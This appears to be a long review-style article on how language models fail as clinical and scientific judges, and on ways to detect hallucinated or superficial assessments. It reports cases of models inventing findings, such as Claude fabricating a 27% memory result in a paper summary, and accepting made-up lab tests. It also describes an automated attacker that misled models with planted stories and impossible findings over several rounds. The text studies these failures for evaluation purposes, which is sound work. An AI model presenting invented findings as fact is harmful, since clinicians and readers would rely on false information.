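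Missing knowledge probably matters more for rarer subjects and languages other than English. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to ten types of error in English, Chinese and Arabic. One type is misreading a laboratory value, such as taking an HbA1c of 5.2%, a normal blood-sugar result, as proof of diabetes. The models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had particular trouble outside English. However, the three sets are not translations of one another, so the texts may also differ in difficulty. Clinicians also found problems in about 12% of the Arabic items.

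### Scoring the quality of summaries

Judging a summary is less clear-cut than finding a planted error, because good reviewers can disagree. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 200 model-written summaries of patients' earlier visits. Seven physicians had scored them for nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. For 40 of these summaries, the study compared the physicians' median scores with each model's median scores over seven runs. The best model, o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 after seeing five scored examples, where 1 means the scores match perfectly. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

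GPT-4o was less discerning. It gave one summary 5 out of 5 for synthesis, citing its "grouping pertinent medical themes", a remark that would fit almost any summary. The physicians' median score was 2, and o3-mini also gave 2 because the points were only loosely grouped and did not pick out the acute problem for an emergency doctor. Discussion between several copies of o3-mini did not help. On another summary, two copies gave organisation a 5, describing the events as chronological, and the group adopted that score. Working alone, o3-mini identified one event that was out of place and gave 3, the same as the physicians.

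An overall correlation can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose nearly every summary deserves 5 for being comprehensible and 3 for synthesis. A judge that always gave those two scores would agree well with physicians without reading the summaries.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, therefore asked which decisions would change if a model replaced the experts. They tested six open models on German hospital texts, then took one of the better judges for each kind of task:

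- When scoring single texts, the model gave a different score from the expert panel 57.2% of the time.
- When choosing the better of two discharge summaries, it changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons.
- When looking for errors in letters to cancer patients, it missed 10% of those that experts had marked as major or critical.

Experts also sometimes differ from one another by a point, which makes the first figure less alarming. But the model's scores were off in consistent directions. On summaries of hospital reports, it scored succinctness 1.3 points too high on average, accuracy 0.7 points too high, and thoroughness too low. The 10% miss rate came with many false alarms. Another judge, medgemma-27b, found as few as 13% of the serious errors under one prompt.

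Pairwise comparisons of summaries give the best evidence of surface matching in this task. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 17% to 34% of choices, depending on the judge, although order has no bearing on quality. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but the selected judge preferred it in only 66.3%. One of the judges had written the competing summaries, but other judges favoured them even more, so self-preference is not the main cause. Pakull and colleagues attribute the bias to stylistic features that model-written texts share. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence on order, because they did not change a summary's style while keeping its content.

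Models do better when the judgement is narrower. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between the judge and physicians in sorting answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that a panel of models could match physicians in checking facts in clinical summaries. Both tasks specified exactly what to look for, whereas the criterion "succinct" requires the judge to decide what a busy doctor could do without.

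### Abstracts that overstate a result

*Spin* is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that audits have found spin in 47–71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. Authors may stress a favourable secondary result, draw conclusions the statistics do not support, or extend the finding to patients they did not study.

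*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had failed on their main measure. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each. One trial found no significant difference in how long two breast cancer drugs, A and B, held back the disease (*p* = 0.43). The published abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results slightly in A's favour. The neutral version concluded that A was not more effective.

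Twenty-two models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the version with spin.

| Who rated the abstract, and how | Effect of spin |
|---|---|
| Human experts, in an earlier study | 0.71 |
| Models, asked only about benefit | 3.38 |
| Models, also given their own verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
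| Models, also given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to look for spin and then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

Spin raised the models' ratings even though they could often recognise it when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of the abstracts correctly when asked directly, but spin still raised its ratings more than it raised the experts'. The models did not apply this knowledge unprompted, much as models in Zyskind's test could identify a research question as open but rarely told the user.

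The versions differ in content as well as wording, though. One abstract with spin, about a test for precancerous changes in the cervix, reported a favourable result in a subgroup and left out the overall result. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit at 7 with this abstract and 3 with the neutral one, which contained the missing figures. Part of such a gap is a reasonable response to different evidence, but the experts faced the same omissions and their ratings changed much less.

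Yun and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from other fields, using neutral versions written by GPT-4o, and found a smaller average effect of 1.99. Spin also remained when models rewrote the cancer abstracts in plain language, so a patient who reads only the rewrite may still get the original's slant.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading wording by asking models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. OpenAI's o1 was right for 92% of trials when it read only the conclusions and 97% when it read the whole abstract. It mistook ten failed trials for successes when it read only the conclusions, but classified them correctly from the whole abstract. In six of these, the conclusions did not mention the main result. One stressed an improvement in a subgroup,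 and one mixed the main result with secondary ones without distinguishing them.

The last two conclusions accurately reported that one treatment had done better, but it was the existing treatment, and o1 apparently assumed that the better treatment must be the new one. These two cases are a good example of a model relying on a familiar pattern when a fact is missing. The other eight mainly show that a judge cannot recover a result that the text omits or states vaguely.

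Models can detect spin very well when asked to look for it. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model scored 60 reference abstracts four times each. It identified all those with spin and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

Some forms of spin also take medical knowledge to detect. Ajdovec and colleagues had small open models check whether the outcome a trial reported was the one it had set out to measure. A planned outcome of HbA1c matches a reported outcome of "glycaemic control", although the two phrases share no words. If a trial planned to measure pain and knee movement but reports only pain, the match is only partial, despite the shared wording. The models made some errors because they failed to recognise abbreviations such as HbA1c, and others because they accepted partial matches. A stricter prompt corrected the partial-match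 errors in one model but made Llama-3-8B reject two-thirds of the true matches. Three models voting together reached an F1 score of 0.78. Older models trained specifically for the task had scored 0.87–0.90, but on an easier version of the data that included duplicates.

### Rating a trial's risk of bias

An honestly written abstract can still describe a badly run trial, so before reviewers combine trials, they rate each one's *risk of bias*, the danger that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. Suppose a report says, "Patients were randomised according to date of birth." A reviewer should rate this part of the trial as high risk, because staff can work out which treatment the next patient will get and may choose whom to enrol. A model that responds only to the word "randomised" would rate it as low risk.

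Honghao Lai and colleagues reported in 2024 that, across 30 trials, ChatGPT rated 84.5% of items correctly and Claude rated 89.5% correctly. Angelika Eisele-Metzger and colleagues got a much worse result in 2025 with Claude 2 and a more demanding rating scheme. The model's overall rating matched that of reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, on only 41% of 100 trials.

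Part of the difference may come from what each study counted as one judgment. The second scheme has five parts, and a serious problem in any part makes the trial high risk. If a model matched the reviewers on each part 80% of the time, independently, it would match them on all five 33% of the time. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

Neither result shows why the models erred. They might have relied on words such as "randomised" or "double-blind", failed to see why an allocation method was predictable, or lacked details that appear only in the trial's protocol. Replacing "date of birth" with "a computer-generated list" in the same report would test the first explanation, because it would change the correct rating but keep the word "randomised".

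### An invented finding in the case

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how models respond to false details in a medical case. They wrote 300 short cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. A similar case, invented here for illustration, might describe a woman with chest pain and a raised level of "serum velmorin", a substance that does not exist. A careful response would flag the test as unfamiliar, but a model might instead treat it as real and explain what the raised level means or recommend treatment for it.

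The six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 66% of cases on average. Telling them in the prompt to use only verified information reduced the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature made no significant difference, so random sampling was not the main cause.

Here the model accepts a false premise. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation, since nobody could know what the invented test measures and the model only had to identify the name as unfamiliar. The warning's effect suggests that the models could often do this. But a warning may also lead a model to treat real but rare findings as doubtful, so a hospital would have to test the warning on both invented findings and rare real ones.

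Planted details can also mislead later models. In July 2026, Pan and colleagues published tests in which an automated attacker tried to make a model violate a physician's criterion that it had previously met, such as referring a patient to the emergency department. The attacker could add a distracting story, a hint towards a biased conclusion or a physiologically impossible finding. It succeeded in an average of 76% of cases against the six models that had done best on the unaltered questions. This average combines all three methods, so it does not measure how often an impossible finding alone would have succeeded.

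### Changes of tone, wording and answer options

Other tests keep the clinical facts but change their presentation. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic language, and in some versions they changed the patient's gender. In an invented example, "I've had chest pain for two days" might become "I've, um, had this awful chest pain for two days, I think." Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *This Treatment Works, Right?* that such changes shifted treatment recommendations by 7–9% on average. Extra spaces have no medical meaning, so a model that responds to them is plainly sensitive to surface form. Hesitant language is less clear-cut, because a doctor might reasonably ask an unsure patient more questions.

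Yun and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with questions about real treatments. Each model read the same trial abstracts and answered a question in a positive form, such as "Is X safe for Y?", and a negative form, such as "Is X dangerous for Y?" Another model classified the direction of the evidence reported in each answer. The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

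The framing affected all eight models, but the effect was small compared with the disagreement that occurred without any change in wording. A patient who asks the same question twice has nearly a one-in-four chance of getting a different conclusion, though some of these differences may be errors by the classifying model. The inconsistency grew when a simulated patient kept up the pressure over several messages. Technical and plain-language questions were about equally affected.

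Exam questions can be changed more drastically by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". Suhana Bedi and colleagues did this in 2025 with 68 questions, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in each. An invented example is a question that asks which organism causes syphilis and offers *Borrelia*, *Pseudomonas*, *Candida* and "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3-70B.

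The models had just answered the same questions correctly, so missing knowledge cannot easily explain why their scores fell. They may have relied on recognising a familiar answer. But rejecting every wrong option is also harder than spotting the right one, and Bedi and colleagues did not measure how much the change would lower doctors' scores. The small drop for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, suggests that working through the options helps.

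A smaller edit also affected models unevenly. Pan and colleagues told models that more than one option could be correct, but left the case and the options unchanged. The median score on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, fell only from 86% to 80%, and o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%. But Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 lost more than 35%.

The best-known figure from that study is that 94% of initially correct MedQA answers became wrong under attack. This measures how easily a determined attacker can mislead a model, not how often an awkwardly worded question will. The attacker had up to five rounds per question and changed its approach after seeing each answer. With five independent rounds, a model that failed 43% of the time in each would fail at least once on 94% of the questions.

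In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that even the order of the answer options affected the models' answers, particularly those of smaller models and Grok 4. Reordering the options doesn't change the medical question, so this is a clear case of surface-pattern matching.

### How can a good diagnostician be so easily swayed?

Despite these weaknesses, models have also achieved excellent diagnostic results. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's account of the study, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical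 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Recall of published cases is unlikely to explain all such results. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 67 hard cases from printed Chinese casebooks and excluded any they could find online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of possible diagnoses included a correct or helpful one 76.1% of the time, compared with 29.5% for experienced gastroenterologists. The model listed 5.6 possibilities on average and the doctors 1.4, but the model's first choice was also right about twice as often (48.9% against 24.3%).

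The same model scored below both doctors on *MEDEC*, and spin raised its estimate of a treatment's benefit more than it raised the experts'. Judging notes and evidence requires different skills from diagnosis. In a diagnostic case, the symptoms, history and test results are normally true, and several of them point to the same disease. A model that links patterns of findings to diseases is using the knowledge the task requires, and one neglected detail may not matter. Relying on those patterns works poorly when a finding is invented or a conclusion is slanted, because the model has to question the text instead of explaining it. Unlike listing possible diagnoses, checking a note also requires deciding when a doubtful sentence is wrong enough to flag.

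Average accuracy can also hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose a system gets 83 of 100 cases right, and gets 83 right again after all the cases are reworded. If the 17 errors fall on entirely different cases the second time, the rewording has changed whether the system is right on 34 cases, but the score is the same. To detect this, researchers have to compare the answers case by case.

In the version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft described in 2025, a language model plays a panel of doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. This design may also offer some protection against a false premise, but only if the panel questions the test results it receives. Researchers could test this by adding one invented result to each of the *New England Journal* cases.

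## How can hallucinated or superficial assessments be detected?

Unlike the researchers who planted errors in papers and clinical notes, a hospital or journal that uses a model every day doesn't know the right answers in advance. It has to compare the model's output with something else, such as further answers from the same model, the source text, or the model's assessment of an altered copy of the document. Each comparison misses some kinds of error, and some automatic checkers rely on surface cues themselves.

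### Semantic entropy

A model that invents an answer will often invent a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) describes a detector based on this tendency. The model is given the same question ten times, with some randomness, and the detector groups its answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if a second program determines that each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer, whereas older measures treated every difference in phrasing as a sign of doubt.

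In the simplest version, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the answers that fall into group *i*, and the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if every answer had a different meaning, and 0 if they all had the same meaning.

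Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models date from 2023, and asking the model worked better with larger models, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller now.

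Grouping answers by meaning can produce false alarms. One model was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

A more serious problem is that ten identical wrong answers also give an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with systematic errors, such as a common misconception learned in training. Surface matching tends to produce systematic errors because the same cue leads to the same wrong answer on every run. For example, a judge that approves any tidily phrased requirement will approve it in all ten runs. Semantic entropy is therefore much better at detecting invented details, such as birthdays, than at detecting superficial reviews.

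For longer texts, the software first splits the text into single claims, and a model writes questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the software averages the entropy over the questions for each claim. The questions are needed because a model that simply regenerated a sentence from a biography might write about the person's family one time and their job the next, which would look like uncertainty. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

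### Which uncertainty measures track which hallucinations?

Semantic entropy is one of many measures of a model's uncertainty that people often use to detect hallucinations. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 of these measures on the four tasks described earlier, using three small models from 2023. Most did moderately well or better on short factual questions, but most were close to chance on RAGTruth, which tests whether a response stays within the supplied text.

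The best measure also changed from task to task. The researchers ranked the measures on each task and compared the rankings using a statistic that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different tasks, the statistic averaged only 0.09–0.13. Knowing which detector does best on trivia questions is therefore almost no help in choosing one for summaries.

| Measure | What it needs | Where it was most useful |
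|---|---|---|
| Contradictions between sampled answers | The answers alone | Short factual answers, long articles |
| Probability of the whole answer | Token probabilities | A cheap baseline on most tasks |
| Whether likely alternative words would change the claim | Token probabilities and an entailment program | Short answers, questions about invented things |
| Attention weights | The model's internal activity | Faithfulness to a source text |

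The results on faithfulness are probably poor because a model can assign high probability to a statement that the source doesn't support. For example, a model may answer with complete confidence that the Olympics took place in Paris when the document in the prompt gives the location as Mars. Detectors that compare sampled answers had the same problem in Hajji and colleagues' experiments.

With Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, response length predicted hallucinations better than any of the uncertainty measures, scoring 0.75. Of the shortest fifth of responses, 27% contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, though, length scored only 0.54–0.57. Length is a surface cue here, and a detector that relied on it would pass a short false summary and flag a long accurate one. Some uncertainty measures still worked among responses of similar length,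 but different ones worked for different models.

Kim and colleagues found another problem when they re-evaluated 14 recent detection and mitigation methods on two models. The detectors gave higher scores to answers that openly expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. A warning adds little to an answer that already admits doubt. The most useful signal depended on the type of error:

- For expressed uncertainty, it was the model's own words.
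- For semantic illusions, which some rewording corrects, it was variation in meaning between answers.
- For confabulations, which no rewording corrects, it was activity inside the model.

Confabulations were also the hardest to fix, even when the model received outside knowledge. Most people who use a commercial model can see only its text, so they can't use the best signal for detecting these errors.

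### Checking one claim at a time

Comparing the output with a source can catch errors that the model repeats every time. A claim checker first splits the output into claims that can be true or false separately. For example, "Known diabetic since 2009, on metformin" contains three: the patient has diabetes, the diagnosis dates from 2009, and the patient takes metformin. For each claim, the checker retrieves the most relevant passage from the record or a reference work. It then tests whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

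The LongWiki task works this way, with Wikipedia as the reference. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the model that judged the claims, the new model marked fewer answers as hallucinated but ranked them by quality in much the same order. Such a checker is therefore more reliable for comparing two texts than for estimating what share of either is false.

Claim checking cannot find an omission, because a missing fact produces no claim to check. If the search retrieves the wrong passage, a true claim will look unsupported. Splitting a text into claims can also remove a necessary condition. "The drug shrank tumours in mice" might become "the drug shrank tumours", which the checker may approve because the passage contains all of those words.

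A checker that matches words can make that last error. Suppose a simple checker measures support by the share of a claim's main words that appear in the source, and the source is the note "No history of diabetes; father had diabetes."

| Claim about the patient | Main words found in the note | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "History of diabetes" | 2 of 2 | No |
| "Patient is not diabetic" | 0 of 2 | Yes |

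The false claim gets full marks, while the true one gets none. A proper entailment test should reverse these scores, but the model that runs the test may have learned the same shortcut, as BERT did.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that partly depends on word overlap. The gate blocks an answer when

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

is above 0.55. *A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree, *P* is how closely the answer matches the answer to a rephrased question, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that occur in the supplied text. Ten of the 50 test questions came with two sources that contradicted each other, so the model should have abstained. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gate let through answers to seven of the ten.

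The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, in words that occurred naturally in the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers are *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26. Even an answer with all three of these values would have *S* = 0.54 and pass. A good entailment test against a single passage would not have helped either, because one source supported the answer. The checker has to compare the claim with every relevant passage and report any conflict.

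*SelfCheck-Eval* (2026), a detector that combines several modules, includes one built on word frequency. It counts the words in several sampled answers and estimates the probability of each word *t* as

*p*(*t*) = (count(*t*) + 1)/(*n* + |*V*|),

where *n* is the total number of words counted and |*V*| is the number of different ones. It then adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. An answer full of words that rarely occur in the other samples looks suspicious. This is cheap and easy to inspect, and it may well catch an invented name. But the formula ignores word order, so "left artery blocked, right artery clear" and "right artery blocked, left artery clear" get the same score. A hospital would need another check for errors of that kind.

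### Telling or training a model to abstain

Once a system can estimate which answers are doubtful, it can withhold them. The simplest way is to tell the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. In Hintsanen's test, this instruction cut GPT-4o's unsupported answers from 30% of the 50 questions to none, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 50% to 6%. But it also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten questions they should have answered. Ten questions are too few to estimate well how often this happens.

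Models do not always follow the instruction. On 100 further questions with no supporting text, GPT-4o abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62 times. The gate made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain on all 100. This result is less impressive because *C* is always 0 when there is no text, so even a perfectly consistent answer starts with *S* at 0.33. The test also counted every answer as a failure, including true ones. The gate could block many correct answers that rely on what the model learned in training.

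Larger tests give a better idea of the drawbacks of abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 2,000 trivia questions. It used Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule on a different scale, with 1 − *t* points for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where *t* is the confidence target.

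One approach stated the target in the prompt and left the model unchanged. Another trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the same points as the reward. A third left the model's answers alone and added a filter, which asked the original model whether each answer was true and converted its response into a probability. The last approach trained a separate copy of the model as a selector, using 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labeled right or wrong. The selector released an answer only if the estimated probability that it was right was above the target.

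The table gives results per 100 questions, averaged over targets of 65% and 85% and calculated from the published error rates and shares of questions answered.

| Approach | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Training the model (best-scoring version) | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Filter using the model's own judgement | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

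Compared with the instruction, training the model removed 28 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost about 24 right ones. The selector removed slightly more wrong answers and lost 19 right ones. Whether avoiding wrong answers justifies losing right ones depends on the use. Someone playing a quiz would probably rather keep the right answers, while a pharmacist might accept losing even more of them to avoid errors.

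The researchers graded by exact matching, which put some correct answers in the "wrong" column. A partial human review of 150 responses found 40 such answers. The review deliberately covered different kinds of cases, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall error rate. The selector still beat the filter after the corrections.

The filter also has a practical failure that its average does not show. At the 85% target, the filter released only two answers to the 2,000 questions, both correct. At the same target, the selector answered about 21% of the questions, and 88.7% of those answers were correct.

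Training the model gave less consistent results than training the selector. Terven and colleagues tried four recipes with three runs each and could not establish that any of the changes between recipes helped. They point to one difficulty in the method, which has the model produce several responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the average of the others. If all the responses are answers, a higher target lowers every score equally and leaves the differences unchanged, so the penalty has no effect on abstention until the model happens to abstain in some of its responses.

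The selector was also less useful on unfamiliar questions. On 500 questions based on real Google searches, it released about 5.4 right answers and 4.1 wrong ones per 100 questions, which scored slightly worse under the scoring rule than declining every question. The researchers had calibrated its probabilities on trivia questions and not adjusted them for the new set, so users should recalibrate a selector on the kind of question they will use it for.

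### A perturbation audit of one requirement

A *perturbation audit* tests whether a confident judge has read the document, which neither abstention nor consistency can reveal. The auditor first changes the document's meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible, which should change the judge's verdict. The auditor then rewords the document without changing its meaning, and the verdict should stay the same. This applies the idea behind the cue gap to assessments. Dycke and Gurevych did something similar when they compared broken arguments with harmless edits.

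Suppose a model checks requirements for a robotic arm against a safety note that reads, "An arm without power has to be at rest within 2 seconds, or it may strike the airlock." The auditor asks only whether each version below meets this need. (The example and all the results are invented.)

| Change | Requirement | Meets the need? |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The arm shall stop moving within 2 seconds of losing power." | Yes |
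| Meaning | "The arm shall stop moving within 20 seconds of losing power." | No |
| Meaning | "The arm shall stop moving within 2 seconds of regaining power." | No |
| Meaning | "The arm shall start moving within 2 seconds of losing power." | No |
| Wording | "On losing power, the arm shall come to rest in no more than 2 seconds." | Yes |
| Wording | "The arm shall stop moving within 2,000 milliseconds of losing power." | Yes |
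| Wording | "If its power fails, the arm shall be stationary no later than 2 seconds afterwards." | Yes |

The question has to be this narrow because a change of wording can legitimately affect other verdicts. For example, a judge that also scores style might reasonably mark down "2,000 milliseconds".

The auditor runs each version many times and records how often the judge approves it. Two numbers summarise the result:

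*M* = approval of the original − average approval of the versions with a changed meaning

*W* = approval of the original − average approval of the versions with changed wording

A judge that reads the requirement should have a large *M* and a *W* near zero.

| Judge | Original | Meaning changed | Wording changed | *M* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 93% | 85 | 2 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 55% | 5 | 40 |
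| C | 98% | 97% | 98% | 1 | 0 |
| D | 95% | 15% | 20% | 80 | 75 |

Judge A behaves as it should. Judge B follows the wording, since it accepts an arm that starts moving when the power fails but often rejects a harmless paraphrase. Judge C approves everything, so it would appear stable in an audit that tested only paraphrases. Judge D rejects almost any change to the original sentence and would score very well if the audit tested only changes of meaning.

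The results for each version matter as well as the averages. A judge that only checks whether the number in the requirement also appears in the safety note would correctly reject "20 seconds", but it would wrongly reject "2,000 milliseconds" and wrongly accept "regaining power". Its *M* and *W* would both be 33. Without those last two versions, auditors could conclude that the judge had read the note when it had only matched numbers.

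Judges also vary between runs, as they did on the space-station requirements. If a judge approves a version half the time on average, its approval rate will typically be off by 11 percentage points over 20 runs and by 5 over 100 runs, just by chance. The auditor should therefore run the original in two separate batches and ignore any effect no larger than the difference between them. Comparing verdicts is also better than comparing explanations. When Kim and colleagues varied the sampling settings, Llama's answers had identical wording only 34% of the time, but their labels for its errors agreed 85% of the time.

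A clean result for judge A covers only the kinds of edit in the audit, and a new edit could still expose a weakness. Kim and colleagues point out the same limit in their rephrasing test, where one more paraphrase can show that a model had the knowledge after all, but no number of failed paraphrases can prove that it didn't. The auditor also needs to know the right verdict for each version, which is easy for a stopping time but much harder for a criterion such as whether a requirement is necessary.

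### What can a human reviewer check?

All these methods leave some cases to a person, and people find fluent errors hard to spot. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the paper analysed poems about environmental change from community workshops, and did not study memory or contain the figure. He noticed the error only because he had written the paper, and says that a precise number makes a sentence feel as if someone has checked it.

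A friendly manner can have the same effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The conversation weakened people's usual doubts about a machine's judgement. Verification tools made users more sceptical, but that helps only if they doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

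An earlier experiment included that distinction. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate answers that were accurate or contained a minor or major hallucination, with or without a warning about possible errors. People rated the accurate answers as the most truthful, followed by those with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. That minor hallucinations were more convincing matters for clinical notes, where an error that looks minor, such as "left" for "right", can be dangerous. The warning helped people detect hallucinations without significantly lowering their trust in accurate answers.

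Time limits what a reviewer can do. Illingworth asks for the original source of each fact and says the check takes about two minutes. At that rate, a document with 40 claims would take 80 minutes, which few doctors or editors have. Suppose a reviewer instead checks ten of the 40 at random, and two of the 40 are false. The chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 44%.

A clean sample is weak evidence that the rest is sound. However, if ten of the 40 were false, the same sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Spot checks can usually identify a document with many errors, but they often miss the few errors in one that is nearly right.

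A reviewer can prioritize names, doses, dates, quotations and the side of the body, which are quick to compare with a source and can do great harm if wrong. Checking that a cited paper exists is also quick, but checking that it supports the claim requires reading the relevant part. Software can help by showing the supporting passage next to each claim, as long as the reviewer reads the passage instead of just looking for familiar words.

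Finding omissions takes longer because the reviewer has to read the source before the summary, or at least list what the summary must contain. This uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. Similarly, an editor can quickly test each objection in a model's review of a paper, but can find the faults the model missed only by reviewing the paper again.
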